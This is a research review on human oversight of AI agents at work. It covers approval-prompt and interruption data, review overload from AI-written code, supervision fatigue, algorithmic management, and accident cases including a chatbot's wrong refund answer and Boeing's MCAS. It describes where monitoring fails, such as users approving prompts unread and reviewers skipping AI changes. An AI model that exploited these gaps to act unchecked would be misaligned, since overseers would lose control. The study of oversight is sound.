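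| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success in sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned sessions, among those that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success means that the model judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation mattered less. People in software jobs had verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. If these results hold more widely, an employer should choose someone who knows the work to direct an agent, even if that person can't do the technical part.

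The link between expertise and success may partly come from how Anthropic measured them. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests also count as evidence of success. Comparing similar tasks doesn't remove this overlap. An independent measure of expertise, such as years in the job, would make the result more convincing.

Each expert prompt typically produced 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and about 600 words for novices, so experts also had more to check. The study did not measure how much of this output anyone read.

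### More automatic approval, more interruptions

As users gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without approval prompts, but they also interrupt it more. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users stopped the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

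Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions could rise even if nobody watches more closely. Users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

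According to a model's classification of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help, so not every interruption means that the user caught a mistake. To learn whether experienced users oversee the agent better, researchers would have to count the errors that users missed as well as those they stopped.

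Most turns leave little time for monitoring, since the median lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, so the agent has to stop when it needs help. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. However, an agent won't stop to ask about an error if it is confident that it is right.

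### Reviewing plans, actions and results

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through the prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands if five of every 1,000 were bad. The experiment with 1,053 testers, who rarely stopped a planted dangerous command, is better evidence. A user may also reject a plan that contains no error, because they prefer another approach or thought of a new requirement after seeing it.

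Even so, the contrast suggests that people put more thought into plans than into single actions. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it covers goals they understand, whereas an approval prompt may show a technical command in the middle of a task with little indication of why the agent needs it. A recruiter whose agent contacts possible candidates could probably do more good by reviewing the search criteria, the draft message and the maximum number of recipients than by approving 300 messages one at a time.

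But a sound plan can lead to bad work. The plan for the bathroom project could have promised a picture of the 3D model, and the client would have had no reason to object until the fake one arrived. Someone therefore also has to check the results, particularly where work that looks good can hide a fault. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly treats steering an agent, monitoring it in real time and auditing it afterwards as separate practices.

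While an agent works, software can enforce limits on its routine actions, as it does in Google's data centres, and ask a person only about actions that nobody can undo. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the person would see eight prompts per 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly. This fails if the software doesn't recognise an irreversible action, so the employer also has to test how well it identifies them.

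The usage figures are consistent with Anthropic's February advice that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, but they don't show that fewer approval prompts lead to less harm.

### When output outgrows review

Checking finished work has a different limit, because agents can help people produce more than their colleagues can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

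| Measure | Before the target | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase in output. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with their colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Starting to use the tools added only about 12%, and the rest came as developers used them more. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

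The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, the number without human review rose about ninefold.

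He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs after an AI-written change than to add features. But these measures don't count defects that nobody has noticed, and people may notice fewer when they read less of the code. They also don't show whether code that works is hard to maintain.

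The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so few firms are likely to see the same gain in output. The pressure on reviewers is more common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveys developers about how they cope with it. Of the respondents, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Interviews suggested that growing volume was leading people to use AI for review. A reviewer who lets AI choose what she reads saves time, but may never open a file that the AI wrongly marks as safe.

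*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for the same pattern in public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very productive contributors accounted for much of it. An employer might therefore learn more from each person's review rate than from the company average.

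### Vendors' records and other kinds of work

Anthropic's studies include only people who use its models, and the company decides what to publish. The June study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present. These would reveal the most about unsupervised execution, and Anthropic says they make up a substantial share of activity. In the February data, an agent that appears to act alone may have its work reviewed by a person at a later stage that Anthropic can't see.

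Claude also classified its own sessions. Anthropic compared the classifications with automatic records, such as whether any code had changed, and found good agreement on what kind of work people were doing. Success is harder to verify, because the company can't see whether anyone later used the result. The automated judge in the Remote Labor Index inflated the success rates of new models more than twofold, which is a reason for caution.

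Software work also dominates the records, accounting for nearly half of the tool calls in the February sample, most use of Claude Code, and all of the recorded work of the 802 developers. Developers can run code, compare it with the previous version and often undo a mistake before a customer notices. The insurance agents that Pan and colleagues describe have no such test, and their developers may learn of an error only when a patient's approval is late or money is lost. A recruiter who stopped approving an agent's messages one by one after 750 sessions would also have no test results to help her decide when to interrupt.

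## Surveys and interviews with workers and employers

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to learn whether people wanted to work with agents the way they did, and how tired they are afterwards. Usage records show only how they worked. Surveys and interviews also reach jobs such as lending and shift work that rarely appear in an AI company's logs. Their main weakness is that people can be wrong about themselves. The developers METR studied believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and workers could misjudge their own mental effort just as badly.

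### How much of a task workers want to keep

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers which of their tasks they would hand to an agent. The Stanford researchers took the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations.

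Each worker first talked about the job in a short recorded interview, then rated only familiar tasks. One question asked how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do all of it. Before answering, workers considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job. Another question used the researchers' Human Agency Scale, which grades tasks by how much human involvement they need:

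- **H1:** The agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** The agent needs a little human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** The person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** The agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

The scale runs in the opposite direction to levels of automation, and Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level isn't inherently better. In Alter's terms, H1 and H2 suit an executing agent and H3 suits coproduction, while an agent at H5 can do little more than supply information or tools. Monitoring and controlling workers has no clear place on the scale, because workers rated only what an agent might do for them.

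The researchers also asked 52 AI experts to judge how far current agents could automate each of the same tasks and which level of the scale was feasible. At least two experts rated each task.

Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, rating them above the midpoint of the five-point scale on average. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. Among ratings at or above the midpoint, the most common reason was that automation would free time for more valuable work (69%). Workers were somewhat less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed. Those in arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17% of tasks, and several said in the interviews that they wanted help with tedious parts of their work but not with creating content.

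Workers' wishes about which tasks to automate correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' views of what agents could do. An employer who automates whatever is technically easiest will therefore often choose work that people would rather keep. Start-ups also seem to take little account of these wishes. When Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match companies backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks, 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers didn't want automated.

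Workers and experts chose the same level on the Human Agency Scale for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level, which means more need for a person, for 47.5% of tasks, and experts did so for about a quarter. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. H1 was the level experts most often judged feasible in 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

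Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the level of collaboration they desire, but the question asked how much "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A travel agent who chose H3 may have meant that software gets bookings wrong rather than that she wants to stay involved. Part of the gap could therefore reflect disagreement about what agents can do, which would shrink as workers gained experience with them. In the recorded interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative views about AI. Of these workers, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared being replaced.

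The popularity of H3 is also in tension with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human–AI combinations performed worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. But workers chose an option labelled "moderate collaboration" and may not have expected the combination to outperform both.

The experts' ratings are uncertain too. Their agreement on the feasible level was about 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They were also judging the agents of early 2025. If agents can now do more tasks alone and workers' wishes haven't changed, the gap has grown.

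### Assistant, arbiter or manager

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who already used AI systems on the job, whereas the Stanford survey asked people to imagine an agent doing their work. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software scheduled shifts, allocated resources or made recommendations to managers. Each had used their system for at least three months. During interviews of about 90 minutes at their workplaces, the workers demonstrated their systems and described what went wrong with them.

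These systems included software that marks findings on medical scans, approves loans and assigns workers to stations. Most were not agents built on language models. The interviews are still useful for assigning roles to newer agents because Lee and colleagues looked at who makes the decision and who has to answer for it, and those questions don't depend on the technology.

Lee and colleagues found that AI held three positions. As an *assistant*, it supports a worker who still makes the decision. As an *arbiter*, it makes a decision that a worker must explain to someone else. As a *manager*, it directs the work, or makes recommendations that everyone is expected to follow. The last row of the table adds the closest of Alter's roles, which they did not use.

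| | Assistant | Arbiter | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found mainly in | Healthcare | Lending | Scheduling, recruiting, allocating resources |
| Who decides | The worker | The system | The system sets the expected course of action |
| What the worker answers for | Her own decision | The system's decision | Any departure from the system's output |
| What an explanation is for | Checking the output against her own reasoning | Telling a customer what happened and what to do next | Questioning patterns that build up over time |
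| What control means | Adjusting the help to her expertise | Adding context and correcting a case | Challenging the rules and the use of data |
| Closest of the six roles | Providing information | Executing activities | Controlling activities |

Users need different things from an AI assistant depending on how much they know. A radiologist in the study wanted the software to warn him when it might perform poorly, for example because a scan didn't match its training data. The systems gave everyone the same output, but experts wanted brief signals that they could compare with their own judgement, while trainees needed a fuller account that would teach them how to reason through a case.

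An agent can move into the manager position without any change in the software. A recruiting director said that the AI's recommendation became the starting point, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The system's official role is to provide information, but it also controls a recruiter's work if she has to justify herself to the team whenever she disagrees with it. PQR Corp, Alter's invented company, could check for this by asking whether hiring managers have to explain more when they reject AlgoRank's shortlist than when they accept it.

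None of the three positions corresponds to monitoring or coproduction. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found every possible position for AI, and with 16 interviews they could easily have missed some. They also can't separate the effects of a position from those of the field, since each position appeared mainly in one field. For example, lenders may need explanations for customers because the AI makes the decision, or because lending always involves explaining refusals.

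### Answering for a decision the system made

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability–authority asymmetry" for situations where workers remain accountable for an outcome although some or all of the authority to decide it has moved to the AI. The clearest case is in the banks, where software approved or refused each loan and staff told customers the decision. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

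Staff often couldn't explain the system's decisions to customers. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He couldn't explain why and could only apologise. Part of his job was to teach customers how to improve their chances, but the system returned little more than a refusal or an instruction to be cautious. He and his colleagues wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what a customer could change to get a different result.

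Two branch managers also suspected from experience that the software's recommendations were too harsh on applicants who had gone bankrupt because of medical insurance problems or a natural disaster. The system gave the managers few ways to record these circumstances or change the recommendation.

A banker who can't see why the system refused a loan, add missing facts or reverse the decision has almost no oversight of the system, even though the bank could cite its staff as evidence that people are involved in every loan. Her presence may even hide this from customers, who may assume that the person they are talking to had some say in the decision.

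A clearer explanation would help the loan officer advise the two friends, but the applicant who went bankrupt after a hurricane needs someone with the power to change the result. Lee and colleagues recommend explanations that staff can pass on to customers and a way to correct individual cases. They didn't test either recommendation or interview customers or the people who chose the software. They also didn't compare these workers with staff who relay a human committee's decisions. Those staff also answer for choices they didn't make, although they may find it easier to ask for the reasons.

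An executing agent could make many more workers spokespeople for an arbiter. If AlgoRank rejects applicants and a recruiter handles their complaints, for example, she has that role even if her job title hasn't changed.

### Software that directs, evaluates and disciplines

Researchers had studied AI in the manager position for years under the name of algorithmic management. An influential 2020 review by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, *Algorithms at Work*, describes three things that employers do with such software, each in two ways:

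- **Directing.** The software restricts what workers can see or choose, or recommends what they should do. A scanner that reveals only the next item to pick is a restriction.
- **Evaluating.** It records what workers do, or rates them, for instance by combining scores from customers.
- **Disciplining.** It replaces workers who do badly, or rewards those who do well with better shifts or pay.

Amazon's warehouse system assigned items, timed workers, and generated warnings and dismissals. In Alter's terms, recording is monitoring, and most of the rest is control. The combination gives an employer more power than any one part would. A worker can ignore a poor recommendation if nobody records whether she followed it, but not if her next shift depends on following it.

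Kellogg and her colleagues call this a contested terrain because workers resist. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheon and Erickson of warehouse workers who play "work games" that subvert the metrics while they appear to comply. Lee and colleagues also interviewed a crew member at a multinational chain whose team followed the scheduling system for a while after each inspection, then went back to its own arrangements. If enough people do this, the employer's data no longer reflect how people work, and decisions based on the data get worse.

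But resistance can harm other workers. A supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system's output "[broke] everything for everyone else". Workers further down saw only their own assignments, but he could see how they depended on each other. The crew member wanted to know why one colleague always worked at the bar, and whether the system gave that station to the fastest person. To find out, workers would need to see how the system assigns stations over weeks, not just an explanation of a single shift. They would also need someone to raise it with, but several now spoke to managers and colleagues less often.

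The software has spread beyond delivery platforms and warehouses. In a survey of employers published by the OECD in 2025, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu found that algorithmic management was already common in most of the countries they studied. Managers often thought that it improved their decisions, but some worried that it was unclear who was accountable, that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic, and that it didn't adequately protect workers' health.

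These are managers' views, and managers may not know how the software affects the people under it. However, their worries about accountability and logic closely resemble the bankers' complaints. Supervisors can also end up in the same position as their staff. Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Özdemir and colleagues in which frontline supervisors took the blame for outcomes they could neither fully understand nor contest.

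### How far employers let agents act alone

In 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology professionals in 177 countries. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, and 60% said agents are blocked from making system changes without approval. Respondents' main worries were accuracy (82%) and security and privacy (77%).

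Over the same period, the share who used agents at work rose from 31% to 59%. Some of this growth may reflect a change in who answered, because *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 survey as a smaller follow-up to the 2025 survey. The respondents were also individuals, so the figures mix company rules with personal habits. "Human intervention" could mean either a careful review or just a click.

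In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed developers who were using coding agents. They kept 203 of the 583 responses, excluding most of the others because people had answered implausibly fast. Of those 203 developers, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This was most common for requests to use the internet or connected tools (36%) and least common for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files (21%).

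Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without checking it, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code and checking actions catch different problems. A reviewer who reads every line of code could still miss a command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger, because the command may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

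Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless users may run into more incidents, so the difference doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives employers little reason to expect that warnings about past accidents will make people read prompts.

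An agent's autonomy depends more on who is using it than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between the 11 activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and the researchers found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards. If employers let individuals decide how much autonomy to give, the agents with the most autonomy may therefore get the least review.

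Wu and colleagues had planned to ask about the five user roles in Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, which range from operator to observer. Pilot participants found the roles slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers used a simple five-point scale instead. If developers struggle to place their own agents among the five roles, an employer that bases a policy on them should include examples.

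### Work that expands to fill the time saved

An agent can save time on a task without shortening anyone's workday. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a 200-person American technology company whose employees had broad access to generative AI. Ye watched people work, attended meetings and held more than 40 interviews, which covered engineering, product, design, research and operations, according to Fortune (2026).

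In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described three ways work intensified. People took on tasks that had belonged to someone else or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the day had fewer natural breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

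Employees took on the extra work voluntarily. They described momentum and new abilities while using the tools, but some felt busier and less able to disconnect when they looked back on their work as a whole. Ye thinks employers may come to expect the extra output. To prevent this, she suggests pauses before major decisions, protected time for concentration, and handling AI output in batches instead of as it arrives.

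The study relies on what one researcher saw and what employees told her. It has no comparison company and gives no figure for how much hours or fatigue rose, and 200 people at a technology firm may be unusually keen on new tools. Press coverage has also made the results sound more certain than they are. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that the added work led to burnout and reduced efficiency in the long run, whereas Ye told Counts that constant switching *can* impair judgement and increase errors.

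Some of the extra work falls on colleagues. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of coding agents, asked people how much time they spent on material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Of the 299 who answered, 55% had handled such material, spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. Some of their suspicions may have been wrong. Still, a survey that asks only how much time people's own tools save would leave these hours out.

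### Tired of checking

Researchers at the consultancy BCG and the University of California, Riverside, studied 1,488 US workers at large companies to find out whether supervising AI is tiring (BCG, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, 2026). According to Rogelberg, workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. In her example, reading and interpreting a model's text involves more oversight than having an agent complete administrative tasks. On this account, an agent that provides information can be more tiring to work with than one that executes activities, presumably because the person has to read everything it produces.

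The researchers also asked about "brain fry", which they defined, according to ITPro, as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users reported experiencing it. The share was 26% in marketing, 18% in software development, and about 9% among managers and leaders. Of the people who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those who didn't report it.

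The question was whether people had *ever* felt this way, so one bad afternoon counts the same as months of exhaustion. It also named AI as the cause, so someone tired for other reasons might have agreed. 14% of the sample is at most about 210 people, so the comparison of quitting intentions is imprecise, and the figures for single occupations are even less precise.

Workers reported their oversight and their fatigue in the same survey, so it is unclear whether oversight causes fatigue. Heavy oversight may tire people, or demanding jobs may both tire people and give them more AI output to check. The same problem affects the finding that workers whose managers gave them training and support reported less brain fry, since well-run companies may offer more training and also have less exhausted staff. BCG, which advises companies on introducing AI, has a commercial interest in problems that better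 management can solve.

Other surveys suggest that more people find AI a relief than a burden. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51% of technical staff who used agents said the agents had lowered their cognitive load, and 31% said they had raised it. The answers were almost unrelated to how many hours people thought they had saved. "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired," one respondent wrote. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) cites a longer-running questionnaire study by Vella and Blincoe, in which developers generally thought that coding assistants helped with cognitive load.

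In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding activities were understanding code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

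If an agent turns five hours of ordinary programming into two hours of difficult checking, the developer works less in total, but those two hours are harder. If the employer then fills the other three hours with more checking, the developer works as long as before, and all five hours are difficult. This may be what happens to people who supervise several agents at once, who Axios reports are at particular risk of "brain fry". Under the fan-out formulas, their time would count as well used.

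### The effort of supervising a coding agent

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied where the effort goes when developers use coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervise the agents.

The developers plan the work first, often revising the plan several times with the agent's help. While the agent runs, they monitor it, wait, or alternate between the two. Afterwards they review the result. If something is wrong, they fix it by hand or tell the agent how to correct it, then review it again. Some also update a file of standing instructions so they won't have to repeat the correction in the next task.

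Developers described waiting as distinct from monitoring. While waiting, one planned the next task and another watched YouTube. Sheridan's older model of supervisory control, which Park and colleagues started from, had no waiting stage. Waiting lets a person supervise several agents, but it also means nobody sees an error until the review.

The researchers then analysed 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments to see what supervision demands of people. Developers wrote about keeping the agent to what they had asked for, getting code that was good as well as functional, and continuing to understand a program they no longer wrote themselves. These demands recur throughout a task because an agent may depart from the plan while it works, add features that the developer notices only during review, and drift further with each correction.

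Developers responded by putting more effort into plans, having one agent check another, and writing down recurring instructions. Some claimed that a good enough plan let an agent run for days or finish in a single pass. These claims need caution because the researchers chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, which probably favoured enthusiasts with elaborate methods. The researchers measured neither workload nor errors, so the study describes the kinds of effort that supervision takes but not the amount. It also doesn't show whether planning reduces the total effort or only moves it earlier.

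### When measured load and reported load disagree

All these workload results depend on what people noticed or remembered. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) measured load directly. Twenty computer science students read six pieces of Java code, three with access to the chatbot Gemini and three without. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated, and the student pressed a button. People respond to the vibration more slowly when a task takes up more of their attention.

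Students' reactions were 11.2% slower when they had AI. The difference was larger while they were reading (12.7%) but persisted during a quiz on the code (6.9%), when the chatbot was no longer available. Yet their ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental workload, didn't differ significantly. They also understood the code equally well, scoring 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it.

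White and colleagues conclude that the students didn't notice the extra effort. But with only 20 people, the questionnaire could have missed a real difference in how hard the work felt. The slower reactions may also come partly from dividing attention between two screens, which would be an effect of the set-up more than of AI. The researchers did exclude the periods when students were typing, since typing would have delayed the button press.

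The students used a chatbot to read short programs that most of them could understand without it. A developer who supervises an agent waits for longer stretches and then has to review a lot of unfamiliar code, so her mental load could be lower on average but much higher at its peak. To test this, researchers could fit the same device to people like Park's 19 developers and compare their reactions while they plan, monitor, wait and review. An employer can't do this routinely, but could ask workers about effort during the work instead of months later, and count the errors they miss towards the end of the day.

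## Accident and incident investigations

An accident investigation starts from a known loss and works back to what the software did, what people could see and who could have stopped it, whereas surveys and experiments show how people supervise software on ordinary days or in a test. Official investigators can demand flight recordings and maintenance logs, so they usually find out more than a company that reports on itself.

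### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

Leveson's *STPA Handbook* introduces System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards. It assumes that parts of a system can cause an accident by interacting unsafely even if none of them has failed. For example, an agent might close a vacancy at the set deadline just after a manager has promised an applicant an extra day. The firm would lose the applicant even though both did their jobs.

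Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, describes four steps. The analyst lists the losses and hazards to avoid, maps who or what controls each part of the system, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out what could cause them. A control action is a command or decision that a person or program uses to influence a process. It can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for an agent that blocks suspicious invoices:

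- Not given: the agent lets a duplicate invoice through.
- Given wrongly: it blocks a genuine invoice.
- Given at the wrong time: it blocks the duplicate after the bank has sent the money.
- Stopped too soon or kept up too long: it lifts the block before the clerk has looked, or keeps it on after she has cleared the invoice.

The cause is often that the controller has wrong or incomplete information. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists faulty sensors, missing or late feedback, and a wrong understanding of the process. Conflicting commands from two controllers are another cause. Since an agent and its supervisor are both controllers, one accident can involve unsafe actions by each.

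Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to systems that contain AI. They expect timing and duration errors to be especially hard to prevent, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. They also warn that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. Using the four categories after an accident has a further weakness, because the missing action is easy to name once everyone knows what happened.

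### Alarms that people missed or switched off

Hospital alarms have a monitoring role. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) reviewed 98 alarm-related events that American healthcare organisations had reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay.

The reports list several contributing factors, which can overlap. Staff had inappropriately turned alarm signals off in 36 events, an alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, signals were not audible everywhere in 25, and settings were improper in 21. In STPA's terms, a missing alarm is an action not given, and an alarm that someone has switched off is an action stopped too soon. An inaudible alarm is a feedback fault, because the monitor has detected the problem but the nurse's understanding of the patient's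 condition hasn't changed.

In a 2010 case, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury when alarms signalled that his heart rate was rising and his blood oxygen was falling. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm indicated that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, which fits the high rates of false alarms that researchers have measured on hospital wards. A nurse who silences a monitor after a morning of false alarms is reacting sensibly, but she also misses the one that matters. The Joint Commission therefore recommends that hospitals fit alarm limits to individual patients and identify when an alarm isn't clinically necessary, as well as train staff to respond.

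On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and about five hours later escaping hydrocarbons exploded. The alarms came too fast for anyone to use. Liquid had kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, and it eventually overfilled the system that carries waste gas to the flare. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that the control system showed the valve as open.

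According to the regulator's full investigation, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is far above the manageable rate given in the later EEMUA 191 guide.

HSE concluded that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, so the unsafe control action was an omission. It also found that the control panel gave no overview of the process, so operators had to piece together the state of the plant from separate readings, one of which was wrong. A display that compared the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it could have shown operators that the readings conflicted, whereas another alarm would not have solved the problem.

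### A wrong answer about a refund

An agent that provides information can cause a loss only if someone acts on that information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page on the same site that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt booked two full-price flights and applied within a week of the first booking, but the airline refused a refund.

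In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

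Air Canada also pointed to the correct page. The tribunal answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check them against each other. An employer may see a source link in an agent's answer as a safeguard, but it protects only readers who have some reason to open it.

The chatbot gave a wrong answer, and Air Canada was slow to correct it. An employee acknowledged the misleading wording in February 2023, almost three months after the booking, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. In the meantime, the chatbot may have given other customers the same answer. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so we can't tell from the case whether a language model invented the rule or somebody entered it by mistake.

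### Software that overruled the pilots

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, software had a controlling role. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

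The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two crashes. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the pilots corrected it with switches on their controls, and five seconds later MCAS did it again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few commands, and all 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor error, killing 157 people.

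The pilots technically had a veto over MCAS and used it repeatedly, but each veto lasted only seconds. To stop MCAS permanently, they had to recognise the problem and use two other switches to disconnect the electric controls for the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS was moving.

The accidents included all four kinds of unsafe action. MCAS wrongly gave a command because the sensor was wrong, and kept repeating it for too long. The Lion Air crew never used the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew apparently did, but too late, after MCAS had left the aircraft pointing down, and the flight data suggest that the cutoff ended too soon, with the switches back on shortly before the final dive.

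Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted command and correct it immediately. When it tested this in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser but did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore didn't experience the warnings this fault triggered on the real flights, including a control column that shook to warn of a stall and messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

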